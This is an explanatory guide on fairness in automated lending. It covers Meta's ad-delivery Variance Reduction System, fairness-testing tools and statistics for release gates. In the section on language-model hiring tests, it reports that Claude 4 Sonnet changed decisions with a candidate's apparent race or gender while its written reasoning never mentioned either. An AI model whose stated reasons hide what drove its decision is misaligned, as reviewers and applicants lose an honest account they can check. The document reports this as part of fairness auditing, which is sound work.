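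Meta worked on the first two parts before it corrected delivery. Under a 2019 settlement with civil rights organisations, it restricted how advertisers could target housing, job and credit adverts. It has also worked to remove protected characteristics from the models that deliver those adverts in the United States and Canada. But Meta acknowledges that seemingly neutral choices and inputs can still make delivery uneven, because people's interests differ and advertisers compete for their attention. Ann didn't see the job advert for the same reason.

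In June 2022 the US government sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act and settled the same day. It alleged that the algorithms choosing who saw housing adverts relied partly on protected characteristics (Justice Department case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*). The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) records that Meta denied any wrongdoing. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System (VRS). It launched the VRS for US housing adverts in January 2023 and extended it to job and credit adverts that October, as Austin (2023), Meta's vice president of civil rights, announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*.

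The VRS compares two audiences for each advert. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any advert on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days, and people who see more adverts count for more. The actual audience is the people who saw this advert, counted once for each time they saw it. The "variance" is the share of those views that would have to move between groups to make the two match:

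variance = ½ × the sum over groups of |share of eligible audience − share of actual views|.

If the eligible audience is half men and half women, and 40% of the views go to men, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. Meta takes sex from people's profiles, estimates race with BISG and adds random noise to the counts to protect their privacy.

Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, describe how Meta's system acts on that number. Every time a housing advert could appear, it enters an auction against other adverts. Its total bid is the advertiser's bid plus a score for quality. A model receives a numerical summary of the user's activity and the direction of the advert's current variance, then chooses whether to raise the bid:

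total bid = advertiser's bid × VRS multiplier + quality score.

Suppose a housing advert has a bid of 10 and a quality score of 3, for a total of 13, and a rival's total is 15. Multiplying the housing advert's bid by 1.3 raises its total to 16, so it wins. One model handles sex and another handles race, and if their outputs conflict, the system does not raise the bid. A second version of the system also lowers bids when an advert has already reached too many people in a group.

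The models never receive an individual user's sex or race. But the VRS can shift an advert's audience from men to women only if the activity summary differs between men and women, so it relies on the same kind of proxy information that a lender tries to keep out of its credit model. The system also corrects the outcome at the last step without identifying which earlier step caused the imbalance. This may be acceptable for adverts, since showing an advert to someone else doesn't deny anyone a loan. A lender that adjusted applicants' scores until the groups balanced would face much harder legal questions.

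Meta's engineers tested the VRS by rerunning auctions from production logs, then ran a two-week live experiment. The table shows how much the system reduced the share of adverts with a variance above 10%.

| Version | Characteristic | Replay | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises bids only | Sex | 84% | 54% |
| Raises bids only | Estimated race | 51% | 30% |
| Raises and lowers bids | Sex | 92% | 76% |
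| Raises and lowers bids | Estimated race | 68% | 54% |

The replay correctly showed that the second version worked better, but it overstated every gain. Timmaraju and colleagues blame the overhead of the live infrastructure and a simulator that didn't fully reproduce real auctions. A lender should also expect live gains to fall somewhat short of the replay, and follow a promising replay with a limited live trial.

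### Targets, results and an outside test

Meta and the Justice Department agreed on what share of housing adverts had to stay within a variance of 10% and what share within 5%. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) reports that Meta met every target from May to August 2024.

| Measure | Target, 300+ views | Result | Target, over 1,000 views | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, within 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
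| Sex, within 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, within 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, within 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

With the department's consent, Meta proposed and paid the independent reviewer, Guidehouse. Guidehouse recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied for each advert and got the same figures, which confirms the arithmetic but not the totals. It also tested Meta's methods on synthetic data and found that the results changed with the cut-off for assigning people to a racial group. Guidehouse accepted Meta's cut-off of 50% as normal practice. Cut-offs cause errors in mortgage data, which is a reason to treat the race figures with more caution than those for sex.

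*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested the system without Meta's help. The researchers ran pairs of identical adverts and labelled one of each pair as housing, which switches on the VRS. The adverts were for things like hair products, golf and university courses rather than housing, because Meta can reject housing adverts that lack the label. Each advert cost $20, ran for a day and targeted North Carolina voters whose race and sex the researchers knew from public records.

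Without the VRS, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs that measured it. With the VRS, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. This is good evidence that the system works as designed, but outsiders can't see the eligible audience. Imana and colleagues estimated it by averaging the audiences of the adverts that used the VRS, which may make those adverts look closer to the target than they were. Still, very different adverts ended up with similar audiences, which is hard to explain unless the VRS had a large effect.

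However, across all 36 pairs, for race and sex together, adverts with the VRS reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12%. In four of six tests with the hair-product advert, fewer people in both groups saw it. So the system sometimes narrowed the gap by reducing the larger group's access without increasing the smaller group's. Imana and colleagues also tried dividing an advert's budget, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than the VRS did.

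The job and credit labels were tested with only the hair-product advert. Labelled as housing, the advert reached an audience that was 43% to 44% Black. Labelled as a job or credit advert, it reached an audience that was 55% to 60% Black, close to the 60% to 65% without any label, and the variance stayed above 10%. The test was small, with one advert and three audiences, but it suggests that the voluntary extension to jobs and credit did much less than the housing version, the only one for which the settlement sets binding targets.

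The targets have two gaps that anyone writing a fairness requirement should avoid. They count views rather than people, so an advert that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero. They also give every advert equal weight, however many people it reaches. The race target allows 19% of the larger adverts to exceed a variance of 10%. Imana and colleagues found that, among about 33,000 political adverts, the largest 19% received 79% of all views. Meta could therefore have met the target while leaving most views uncorrected, although there is no evidence that it did.

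The agreement ran for four years, and the Justice Department had said that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. Neither the department nor Meta appears to have announced an extension or said whether the VRS still operates. Meta had to report every four months, but as of December 2025, the latest reviewer's report on the department's case page was from October 2024, with an update in December 2024. As of July 2026, Austin's announcement had no update after December 2023.

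Meta kept its special categories for housing, job and financial adverts after the term ended. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' policies, compared the 28 June and 1 August versions of Meta's help page on those categories and found only two edited sentences. But Meta could keep the categories and switch off the bid adjustments behind them. Outsiders could check for this by repeating Imana and colleagues' paired adverts, which need only an ordinary advertiser's account.

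## Writing the fairness tests

An ordinary software test compares one output with a known right answer. If the lender's code gives a monthly repayment of $212 and a hand calculation gives $210, the code is wrong. But when the decision flow refuses someone from group B, an engineer can't tell from that refusal alone whether it was fair. The engineer has to compare it with other decisions, and needs a rule for which differences count as failures. Software testers call such a rule an oracle, and the difficulty of finding a suitable one the oracle problem.

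Fairness tests need more than one oracle because definitions of fairness conflict. *Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 100 papers, notes that different definitions can require different oracles. Two oracles cover most tests. One compares groups and needs a limit, which FAIR-01 supplies. The other compares two applicants who differ only in, say, sex, and the test fails if they get different decisions. An earlier paper, also called *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017), bases its method on comparing pairs because this works even when nobody knows the right decision.

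The lender's tests range from single calculations to the whole decision flow. The examples here are in Python and leave out some helper functions.

### Testing the calculations and the data

The smallest tests check the code that computes the fairness measures, using cases that an engineer has worked out by hand:

```python
def impact_ratio(offers, applicants):
    rates = [offers[g] / applicants[g] for g in applicants]
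    return min(rates) / max(rates)

def test_impact_ratio():
    people = {"A": 8000, "B": 2000}
    assert impact_ratio({"A": 4000, "B": 840}, people) == approx(0.84)
    assert impact_ratio({"A": 3360, "B": 1000}, people) == approx(0.84)
```

In the second case, group B has the higher selection rate. A function that always divided B's rate by A's would return 1.19, and the lender would miss the disparity against group A. The tests also need a case for empty groups. Many data libraries return "not a number" for 0 ÷ 0, and checking whether that value is below 0.80 always gives false. A release test that fails only when the ratio is below 0.80 would therefore pass a group with no applicants.

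These tests check only the arithmetic. They would still pass if the model refused everyone in group B.

Data tests run before training. This one reads the log of group counts from the data-preparation code:

```python
def test_data():
    for step, before, after in log:
        kept = after / before
        assert kept.min() / kept.max() >= 0.90, step
    assert not {"group", "sex", "nationality"} & set(training.columns)
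```

The step that drops loans with no recorded income fails because it keeps 94.5% of group A and 72% of group B, a ratio of 0.76. The last line fails if the training data contains a banned input. Data tests are easy to run and identify the step that failed, but they can't show whether anyone's decision changes, so a failure on group counts should start an investigation rather than block a release.

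### Group tests and paired tests

A group test runs the model on applications it hasn't seen and compares the results by group:

```python
def test_model_by_group():
    approved = credit_model(test_applications)
    for grouping in ["group", "sex", "group x sex"]:
        offers, people = count_by(grouping, approved, labels)
        assert impact_ratio(offers, people) >= 0.80
```

Comparing a model's results across groups finds a disparity whatever its cause, including proxy variables nobody suspected. The comparison needs group labels and enough people in each group, and it doesn't show how the model treats any individual.

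A paired test needs no group labels. It takes real applications, changes one thing and counts the decisions that change with it:

```python
def share_changed(decide, people, column, value_1, value_2):
    first = decide(people.assign(**{column: value_1}))
    second = decide(people.assign(**{column: value_2}))
    return (first != second).mean()

def test_pairs():
    assert share_changed(flow, people, "sex", "F", "M") == 0
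    assert share_changed(flow, people, "postcode",
                         NORTHSIDE, SOUTHSIDE) <= 0.01
```

The test on sex is useful even though FAIR-01 bans sex from the credit model, because the same record passes through other components and someone may add the column to one of them by accident. The test on postcode checks for reliance on a known proxy. It will miss group information that is spread across many other inputs, as it was in the lender's proxy test.

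A quicker version alters a whole column at once, for instance by shuffling its values among applicants or giving everyone the same value. In *FairPipes*, Molinier, Temple and Perrouin (2024) did this to the protected characteristics in three public datasets, with seven types of model and 53,900 runs. Perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network, were most sensitive to the changes, while support vector machines, which separate cases with a boundary, were hardly affected. Molinier and colleagues also inserted a value the model had never seen, such as "null", which imitates an application form that gains a new answer option.

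Group and paired tests can give opposite results for the same model. Suppose a model approves everyone with an income above $3,000 a month, which includes 50% of group A and 35% of group B. The model passes the paired test because it doesn't use the applicant's group, so changing the group doesn't change the decision. But it fails the group test, with an impact ratio of 0.70.

Suppose a second model does use group membership. Applicants under 40 need a credit score in the top 60% if they are in group A, but in the top 40% if they are in group B. For applicants aged 40 and over, the thresholds are swapped. If half of each group is under 40 and scores have the same distribution across both groups and age bands, the model approves half of each group.

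| Invented model | Group A approved | Group B approved | Impact ratio | Decisions that change with group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income rule | 50% | 35% | 0.70 | 0% |
| Thresholds that depend on age and group | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 20% |

The income rule passes every paired test on group membership but fails the group test. The second model does the reverse. In another example of the reverse, from Galhotra and colleagues, a bank approves a random 30% of one group and the 30% with the most savings in the other. The selection rates match, although the bank selects from the two groups in completely different ways.

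So the lender needs both kinds of test. A failed paired test on sex shows that the decision depended on sex itself, which is hard to defend under any discrimination law. A failed group test has the most legal weight where disparate impact still applies, as it does to home loans in the United States.

### Regression tests and end-to-end tests

Engineers use the term regression test for a check that a new version hasn't broken something that used to work. (It has nothing to do with the statistical method.) For fairness, the lender replays the same applications through the live version and the new one:

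```python
def test_against_live_version():
    old, new = replay(cases, live), replay(cases, candidate)
    assert ratio(new) >= ratio(old) - 0.02
    for g in ["A", "B"]:
        assert newly_refused(old, new, g) <= 0.05
```

The last check finds changes that the impact ratio doesn't show. Suppose both versions offer loans to 840 of the 2,000 people in group B, but the new one refuses 150 people whom the live one accepts, and accepts 150 others. The ratio stays the same, yet 7.5% of group B would lose a loan offer, and somebody should find out who they are.

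A regression test does not detect problems that the live version already has. It can also miss a slow decline, because if each release may lower the ratio by 0.02, five releases can take it from 0.90 to 0.80 without failing the test. Also comparing each candidate with a fixed older version prevents this.

End-to-end tests apply FAIR-01 to the final offer, after every automated and human step:

```python
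def test_fair_01():
    offers = replay(latest_complete_applications, whole_flow)
    for grouping in ["group", "sex", "group x sex"]:
        assert impact_ratio(*count_by(grouping, offers)) >= 0.80
```

Only a test of this scope would have caught the lender's three steps, which failed together even though each had passed alone. It also covers the parts of a system that don't use machine learning, such as the lender's eligibility rule. Chen and colleagues found no published work on fairness tests for these parts. However, staff have to spend time reviewing some cases afresh, and the result doesn't show which step to fix.

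### Generating test cases automatically

Paired tests built from past applications cover only the kinds of people who have already applied. If the model treats self-employed women under 25 badly and the lender has had only three such applicants, the tests will probably miss the problem, so test-generation tools generate artificial applicants.

Galhotra and colleagues built an early one, called Themis. An engineer lists the model's inputs and their possible values, with numbers such as income sorted into bands. Themis then works as follows:

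1. Choose a random value for every input except the protected characteristic.
2. Run the model once for each value of the protected characteristic.
3. Record whether the decision changed.
4. Repeat until the share of changed decisions is known precisely enough.

The result estimates how many possible applicants would get a different decision if, for example, only their sex were different. Themis can also skip many combinations of characteristics. If changing sex alone alters more decisions than the engineer allows, changing sex and race together must alter at least as many, so Themis doesn't need to test the pair. Such shortcuts make the set of tests 100 to 1,000 times smaller.

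Galhotra and colleagues ran Themis on 20 decision-making programs, 12 of which came from earlier work on avoiding discrimination. Some of those 12 still did badly, and in the worst case the decision depended on a protected characteristic for 98% of the inputs in one part of the range.

Random search is inefficient when the problem is rare. If the decision depends on sex for one possible applicant in 1,000, then 1,000 random pairs will miss it 37% of the time. *Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay, 2018) introduced a directed search called Aequitas (not the 2018 bias-auditing toolkit of the same name). The search starts with random sampling, then looks around each failure it finds, on the assumption that failures lie close together. Suppose the model approves a man with an income of $2,900 and debts of $400 but refuses an otherwise identical woman. Aequitas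 would next try nearby values, such as an income of $2,950 or debts of $350. In its most directed form, it also learns which inputs are worth changing and in which direction. Udeshi and colleagues report that up to 70% of the inputs it generated were discriminatory.

Later tools replaced trial and error with gradients, which measure how strongly the model's output responds to a small change in each input. *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances* (Ma, Tian and colleagues, 2022) describes how two of these tools, ADF and EIDIG, use gradients in two phases. They start with two people who differ only in the protected characteristic and change the other inputs, for both people, in whichever direction pushes the two outputs apart. Once the decisions differ, the tools look for more failures nearby by changing the inputs that affect the output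 least, so the new pair will probably fail too. EIDIG needs fewer calculations than ADF because it reuses earlier gradients.

This is efficient, but the tool needs access to the model's internals, and it works only for models whose output changes smoothly, such as neural networks. Many credit models consist of decision trees, whose output jumps from one value to another. For those, the lender is limited to tools like Themis and Aequitas, which only need to run the model.

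The results of all these searches depend on where they start. Ma and colleagues improved the starting points by training a second model on data in which they had altered everyone's protected characteristic. When the two models disagree about a person, the original model is likely to be using that characteristic. Starting from these people, existing tools found an average of 3,038 discriminatory inputs instead of 1,803.

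Those two averages come from the same models, which is a reason not to base a release limit on such counts. A directed search concentrates on inputs where failures are likely, so its count reflects the quality of the search as much as the fairness of the model. Themis samples at random, so its percentage can at least be compared between releases.

### The problem of implausible people

Randomly generated applicants can be impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history. The model never learned from anyone like that, and the lender will never receive an application from one. Changing only the protected characteristic can also create an impossible applicant, such as a woman whose relationship to the head of the household is "husband".

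Galhotra and colleagues reply that testing only realistic inputs can hide discrimination in the program. But they accept that a bank may care mainly about people who resemble its customers, and they propose also measuring discrimination in that narrower population.

Other researchers try to make the generated people more realistic. Some tools change related inputs along with the protected one, so that "husband" becomes "wife" when sex changes. This requires knowing which inputs are related, which nobody fully knows for real data. Another tool, LIMI, learns a compressed description of real records and searches within it. In *Fairness Invariants*, Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave each tool an hour on the same neural network, and LIMI found 38,049 discriminatory pairs while Themis found 7,173. Counts from different searches are a poor comparison, as explained above, but these don't suggest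 that impossible people are the main source of failures.

An implausible pair is still good evidence of a bug because it shows that the program's decision can depend on the characteristic, but it doesn't reliably indicate how many people the bug would affect. The lender can use generated applicants to find bugs and real applications to decide how serious they are.

### Fairness invariants

A generator can produce thousands of failing pairs, too many to read. Akash and colleagues condense them into rules with a tool called Remi. An invariant is a condition that holds every time a program runs, and the one they want is that changing the protected characteristic never changes the outcome. Remi labels each pair by whether the invariant held, then trains a decision tree to predict that label from the other inputs. Each branch that leads to failures becomes a rule.

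In a simplified program for predicting reoffending, changing a person's sex changed the outcome for 206 of 6,908 people. One rule described all 206: age 20 or under, with at most three prior offences. An engineer can act on this rule much more easily than on 206 separate cases.

The rules can also act as guardrails in the live system. When a new case matches a rule, the system passes it to a person instead of deciding automatically. For the reoffending program, this removed all 206 failures and held back nobody else. In a hiring program with 30,000 simulated applicants, the guardrails cut failures from 2,250 to 2 but also held back 2,670 applicants whose outcome didn't depend on ethnicity. If both counts refer to the same 30,000 applicants, about one in six would have to wait for a human decision.

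The decision code in that hiring program uses college rank and years of experience and never reads ethnicity, but the simulation makes college rank depend partly on ethnicity. Remi found the failures because it changed college rank along with ethnicity. The program would have passed a paired test that changed only ethnicity.

Akash and colleagues also tried Remi on 20 neural networks trained on census and bank-marketing data. The guardrails reduced failures by 42% to 95%, depending on the network and on which tool had found the failing pairs, although the paper's abstract gives 70% as the largest reduction. On one network, the guardrails prevented 3,062 failures and wrongly held back 1,323 cases. Retraining the networks on the failing pairs, the usual alternative, was less reliable. It sometimes increased failures, and a few retrained networks stopped predicting the favourable outcome for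 anyone.

The rules cover only the failures that the search found, so a lender would have to repeat the search after each change to the model. Guardrails also move the problem to manual review instead of fixing it. If reviewers treat the two groups differently, sending more cases to manual review could widen the gap in final decisions.

### Name-swap tests for language models

Suppose the lender adds a language model that reads each file sent to manual review and recommends approval or refusal. Its input is text, so there is no "sex" column to change. The usual solution is to swap the applicant's name for one that readers associate with another group:

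```python
def name_swap(files, names_a, names_b):
    only_a = only_b = 0
    for file in files:
        a = recommend(PRODUCTION_PROMPT, rename(file, choice(names_a)))
        b = recommend(PRODUCTION_PROMPT, rename(file, choice(names_b)))
        only_a += a and not b
        only_b += b and not a
    return only_a, only_b
```

The renaming has to cover email addresses, signatures and pronouns as well, or the model will see a file that contradicts itself.

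Economists have long sent employers pairs of CVs that differ only in name, and Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated the exercise with 14 language models. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates for real American job postings. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, called back only the candidate with the distinctively White name in 953 pairs and only the one with the distinctively Black name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. The other pairs got matching decisions and carry no information about the gap. To check whether 953 against 443 could be chance, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test:

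(|953 − 443| − 1)² ÷ (953 + 443) = 186.

Anything above 3.84 would be unusual if the model had no preference, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

A name-swap test can also fail when no group is at a disadvantage. Llama-3.1-8B gave different decisions in 3,643 pairs, or 15%, but the gap between the groups was only 3 points. Many of those decisions may have changed because the names were different, regardless of the group they suggested. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a study of nearly one million CV summaries written by language models, uses the term "symmetric instability" for cases where the wording of the evaluation changes with the name but no group consistently loses out. The lender can measure this by also swapping names within a group. If 15% of recommendations change between groups and 14% change within one, most of the changes come from the model's general sensitivity to names.

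CVs still need the test after names are removed, because hobbies, languages and volunteering can also suggest a candidate's group. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) describes a test for such details in anonymised CVs. Each of 18 models compares a CV containing these details with a neutral version of the same CV, then repeats the comparison with the order reversed, because language models may favour whichever document comes first.

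### How realistic context changes the result

Early studies of hiring found that a simple instruction not to discriminate removed nearly all bias by race and gender. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this held in more realistic conditions. They took real CVs from information technology, varied the names, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, and the results are averages over the four. They then added details an employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

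The table shows the gap in interview rates between Black and White candidates for commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

| Prompt | Gap |
|---|---|
| Instruction against bias, yes-or-no answer | Near zero |
| The same, with Meta's company details | 6 to 9 points |
| Company details, with reasoning before the answer | None measurable |
| Company details, reasoning and "top 10% only" | Gap returns |

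Open models behaved similarly. The gap for Mistral Small, for example, rose from 2 points to 11. When a gap appeared, it always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's careers page was the cause, but removing it made little difference.

Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. A lender therefore can't replace paired tests with a review of a model's explanations.

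Editing the model's internal calculations did help. Karvonen and Marks found the directions that corresponded to race and gender, and set the value along each to a neutral midpoint. This kept the gap below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1, but slightly reduced the model's general ability. The method requires access to the model's internals, which a lender that rents a commercial model doesn't have.

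The study covered only two races, two genders and mostly one occupation, and its prompts usually lacked a detailed job description. It also doesn't show that context always matters. *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, a research summary from the Wharton business school, describes differences of a few percentage points that stayed much the same when researchers changed the prompt or the make-up of the hiring school district.

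Nobody seems to have repeated Karvonen and Marks's experiment exactly on models from 2026. The closest study, by Gao and colleagues, tested models released up to April 2026. Every model from 2024 or later either showed no clear racial gap or favoured Black candidates by at most 3 points. Those gaps run in the same direction as Karvonen and Marks's but are smaller. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender. But the prompts gave only the firm, job title, location and date, without the culture description or the "top 10%" instruction, so we can't tell from these results whether newer models would pass the harder test.

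The lender should therefore test with its exact production prompt, including its lending policy and any instruction about how many applicants to accept, and repeat the test whenever the wording or the model version changes. It should check the approval rate before measuring the gap, because a model that rejects everyone has no gap to measure. Karvonen and Marks had to replace Claude 4 Sonnet in the "top 10%" test because it rejected almost everyone.

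Past decisions are part of the context too. Tech Brew, a technology newsletter, reports on a study of models including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The study found that newer models sorted ethnic groups into different types of job more than older ones did, because they drew conclusions from a few earlier outcomes. A name-swap test that presents one file at a time would miss this, so if the lender's model can see previous cases, the test has to include a realistic history of them.

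## Deciding pass or fail at the release gate

Some of the lender's tests, such as the check for banned inputs, take seconds. Others take days because they include manual review. The lender can't run every test on every edit, so it needs several release gates, points in the pipeline where a failed test stops a change from going live. It also has to know when a measured gap is too large to attribute to chance, because otherwise the gates will block fair models and release unfair ones.

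### When each test runs

| Stage | Tests | If a test fails |
|---|---|---|
| Each change to code or settings | Calculations, banned inputs, paired tests on a few hundred applications | The engineer has to fix the change |
| After each training run | Group counts in the data, group tests on the model, comparison with the live version | Somebody investigates before the model goes further |
| Before release | FAIR-01 on final offers, including manual review | No release without a waiver |
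| Trial on live cases | Comparison of the new version's decisions with the live ones | The release waits |

In the trial, often called a shadow deployment, the new version decides each incoming application alongside the live version, but applicants receive only the live version's decision. This can reveal faults that a replay of old cases misses, such as address data that arrives too late for the eligibility rule to use. The trial is a poor way to measure gaps between groups because it covers too few applications. In two weeks the lender might receive 800 applications from group A and 200 from group B, and with selection rates near 50%, chance alone can move the measured gap by about 8 percentage points either way.

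Ahmed (2026), in *CTML*, proposes running machine-learning tests in general on a similar schedule, from an engineer's own computer to the live system, and keeping every result permanently so that teams can spot slow declines. The case study uses synthetic sensor readings from industrial machines, so it doesn't show how well fairness tests work on such a schedule.

### Waivers and records

Nobody should be able to waive a failed calculation test or a banned input, because an engineer can simply fix the fault. A failed group test is different. Suppose the live version has an impact ratio of 0.75 and a new version has 0.79. FAIR-01 blocks any release below 0.80, but blocking this one would leave applicants with the worse version. The fair-lending officer could reasonably grant a waiver, and the lender would keep a record like this invented one:

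```yaml
release: decision flow 4.12
attempt: 3
requirement: FAIR-01, version 3
applicants: {A: 8000, B: 2000}
offers: {A: 4000, B: 790}
impact_ratio: 0.79
result: fail
waiver:
  granted_by: fair-lending officer
  granted_on: 2026-12-04
  expires: 2027-03-04
  reason: live version has a ratio of 0.75
```

The counts let somebody recalculate the result later, and the attempt number matters because a team that keeps retraining will eventually pass by luck. The gate acts only on new releases, so a waived version stays live after its waiver expires unless someone acts. The software should therefore alert the officer before the expiry date, and the officer must then renew the waiver, require a fix or return to an earlier version.

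### How existing tools apply limits

TensorFlow Extended is a set of pipeline tools built around TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. Its Evaluator component works as a release gate. According to TensorFlow's *The Evaluator TFX Pipeline Component*, an engineer chooses the metrics, their limits and the "slices" of data to check, such as one slice for each group. If the model meets every limit on every slice, the Evaluator marks it as "blessed", and another component, the Pusher, may then send it to production.

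TensorFlow's guide to validation describes two kinds of limits. A value threshold sets a fixed minimum or maximum, and a change threshold compares the new model with a baseline, usually the last model that passed. The guide's example, which slices trips by starting hour, requires at least 50% accuracy and no drop from the baseline. The first run has no baseline, so the Evaluator does not apply the change threshold. When a model fails, the output file lists the metric, the limit and the observed value.

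A lender could easily misuse both kinds of limit. A minimum true positive rate of 70% in every group would pass a model with 95% in one group and 71% in another, because the limit applies to each group separately. To limit the gap itself, the engineer needs the "cross-slice" thresholds listed in TensorFlow's *tfma.MetricConfig*. A rule that no group's result may fall at all is too strict. If a new model is exactly as good as the old one, each group's measured result still has about an even chance of falling slightly, so with four groups the model would pass only about one time in 16.

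MLflow, another tool for managing models, also checks metrics against fixed limits and for changes from a baseline. It treats a missing metric as a failure, which is safer when a group has no applicants.

The Evaluator slices data by the columns in the evaluation dataset, so that dataset would have to include the group labels. LinkedIn's LiFT keeps the labels separate and also works on data too large for one computer. Vasudevan and Kenthapadi describe its use in three LinkedIn pipelines with 3.5 to 28 million records. Calculating the fairness measures there used about a tenth of the computing resources needed to score the test data. Joining the labels took about half the time.

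LiFT uses a permutation test to check whether a gap could be due to chance. It shuffles the group labels many times and counts how often the shuffled data produce a gap as large as the real one. A random sample of about 100,000 records was enough, so the test could run on a single machine. LiFT reports the result, and people decide whether the gap is worth acting on. In one pipeline, it flagged a bias against people of unknown gender in a single country. The engineers found that the data for that country included very few people recorded as men or women, which made the comparison unreliable.

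### How far chance can move a result

The standard error describes how much a measured gap would typically vary if the lender drew new applicants from the same population. For the difference between two selection rates p₁ and p₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ people, it is

standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂].

In the earlier example, the new version would offer loans to 50% of the 8,000 people in group A and 42% of the 2,000 in group B, a gap of 8 points with a standard error of 1.2 points. About 95% of the time, a measured gap falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true one, so the true gap probably lies between 5.6 and 10.4 points. The uncertainty is about future applicants, whom the release will affect, since the lender already knows the exact gap among these 10,000.

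The same reasoning gives the number of people a test needs. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, set out the formula for several fairness measures. For selection rates in two groups of equal size, it becomes

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ gap².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size if it exists (80% power). When the rates are near 50%, the bracket is about 0.5.

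| True gap | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 |
| 5 points | 1,570 |
| 2 points | 9,800 |
| 1 point | 39,200 |

Halving the gap you want to detect quadruples the number of people you need. Unequal groups also raise the total. If 80% of applicants are in group A, detecting a 5-point gap takes about 4,900 people, compared with 3,140 when the groups are equal, because the small group contributes most of the uncertainty. A lender recruiting a test panel should usually recruit equal numbers from each group. Differences in true positive rates tend to take more people to detect, because only people with a good outcome count towards those rates. In an income-prediction example, Singh and colleagues needed about 1.6 times as many people for true positive rates as for selection rates.

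In very large datasets, a significance test would flag almost any difference between groups, even a trivial one. With 14 million people in each group and rates near 50%, chance can move the gap by only about 0.04 percentage points. A release gate therefore needs a limit on the size of the gap as well as a significance test.

### A gate that fair models would usually fail

*Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (Hossain, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for models that predict heart disease. The gate blocks a model and automatically starts retraining if the demographic parity difference or the equalized odds difference between men and women exceeds 0.05 on the validation data. The main dataset has only 303 patients, and a fifth of them make up the validation data.

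That leaves about 61 people. If a third are women, the gate compares roughly 20 women with 41 men. With selection rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference is √(0.25/20 + 0.25/41), or 0.14, almost three times the limit. A model with identical long-run selection rates for men and women would fail the parity check about 72% of the time. Hossain and colleagues split the data so that each part had the same mix of sex and diagnosis, which removes some of the noise. Even so, a fair model with 88% accuracy would fail more than half the time.

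The gate also lets unfair models through. By the simpler calculation, a model with a true gap of 15 points would pass about 16% of the time, compared with 28% for a perfectly fair one. Retraining after each failure makes this worse. With fresh validation data each time, a model with the 15-point gap would have a 58% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Reusing the same data wouldn't help, since the team would gradually select a model that happens to suit those 61 patients.

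The equalized odds check uses even less data. If ten of the women have heart disease, a changed prediction for one of them moves the women's true positive rate by 10 percentage points, twice the limit.

The published results from before and after mitigation also can't describe the same patients. Before mitigation, the model's parity difference was 0.31 and its equalized odds difference was zero. When error rates are equal, the gap in selection rates can't exceed the gap in disease rates, so the disease rates of men and women must differ by at least 31 percentage points. After mitigation, the parity difference was 0.04, the equalized odds difference was 0.03, and accuracy was 86%. If about half the patients have heart disease, those figures are possible only if the disease rates differ by at most about 10 points. The reported improvement from 0.31 to 0.04 is therefore weak evidence that the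 method works.

The paper's abstract reports that the parity difference stayed within 0.05 "in production", but the 30-day monitoring period was simulated. Elsewhere, the paper describes a monitored parity difference of 0.07 as compliant, although the gate would block a new model with that result. The gate is much better suited to the study's largest dataset, which has 70,000 records. A fifth of that is 14,000 people, so the standard error is below 0.01, and the models' parity differences of 0.01 to 0.02 are well within the limit.

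### Confidence intervals and proof of near-equality

The simplest improvement is to calculate a confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, and compare the whole range with the limit. The lender's new version has an impact ratio of 0.84, with a 95% interval from 0.79 to 0.89. The measured ratio passes FAIR-01's limit of 0.80, but the true ratio could plausibly be just below it.

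*Fairness Indicators*, Google's guide to its TensorFlow fairness evaluation tool, tells users to consider confidence intervals and warns that results for small slices of the data may be inaccurate. However, the intervals are optional, according to TensorFlow's page on running the tool. The tool calculates them by bootstrapping, which repeats the measurement on 20 randomly reweighted versions of the data. With only 20 repetitions, the estimated standard error can easily be off by a sixth, so a result close to a limit needs more repetitions.

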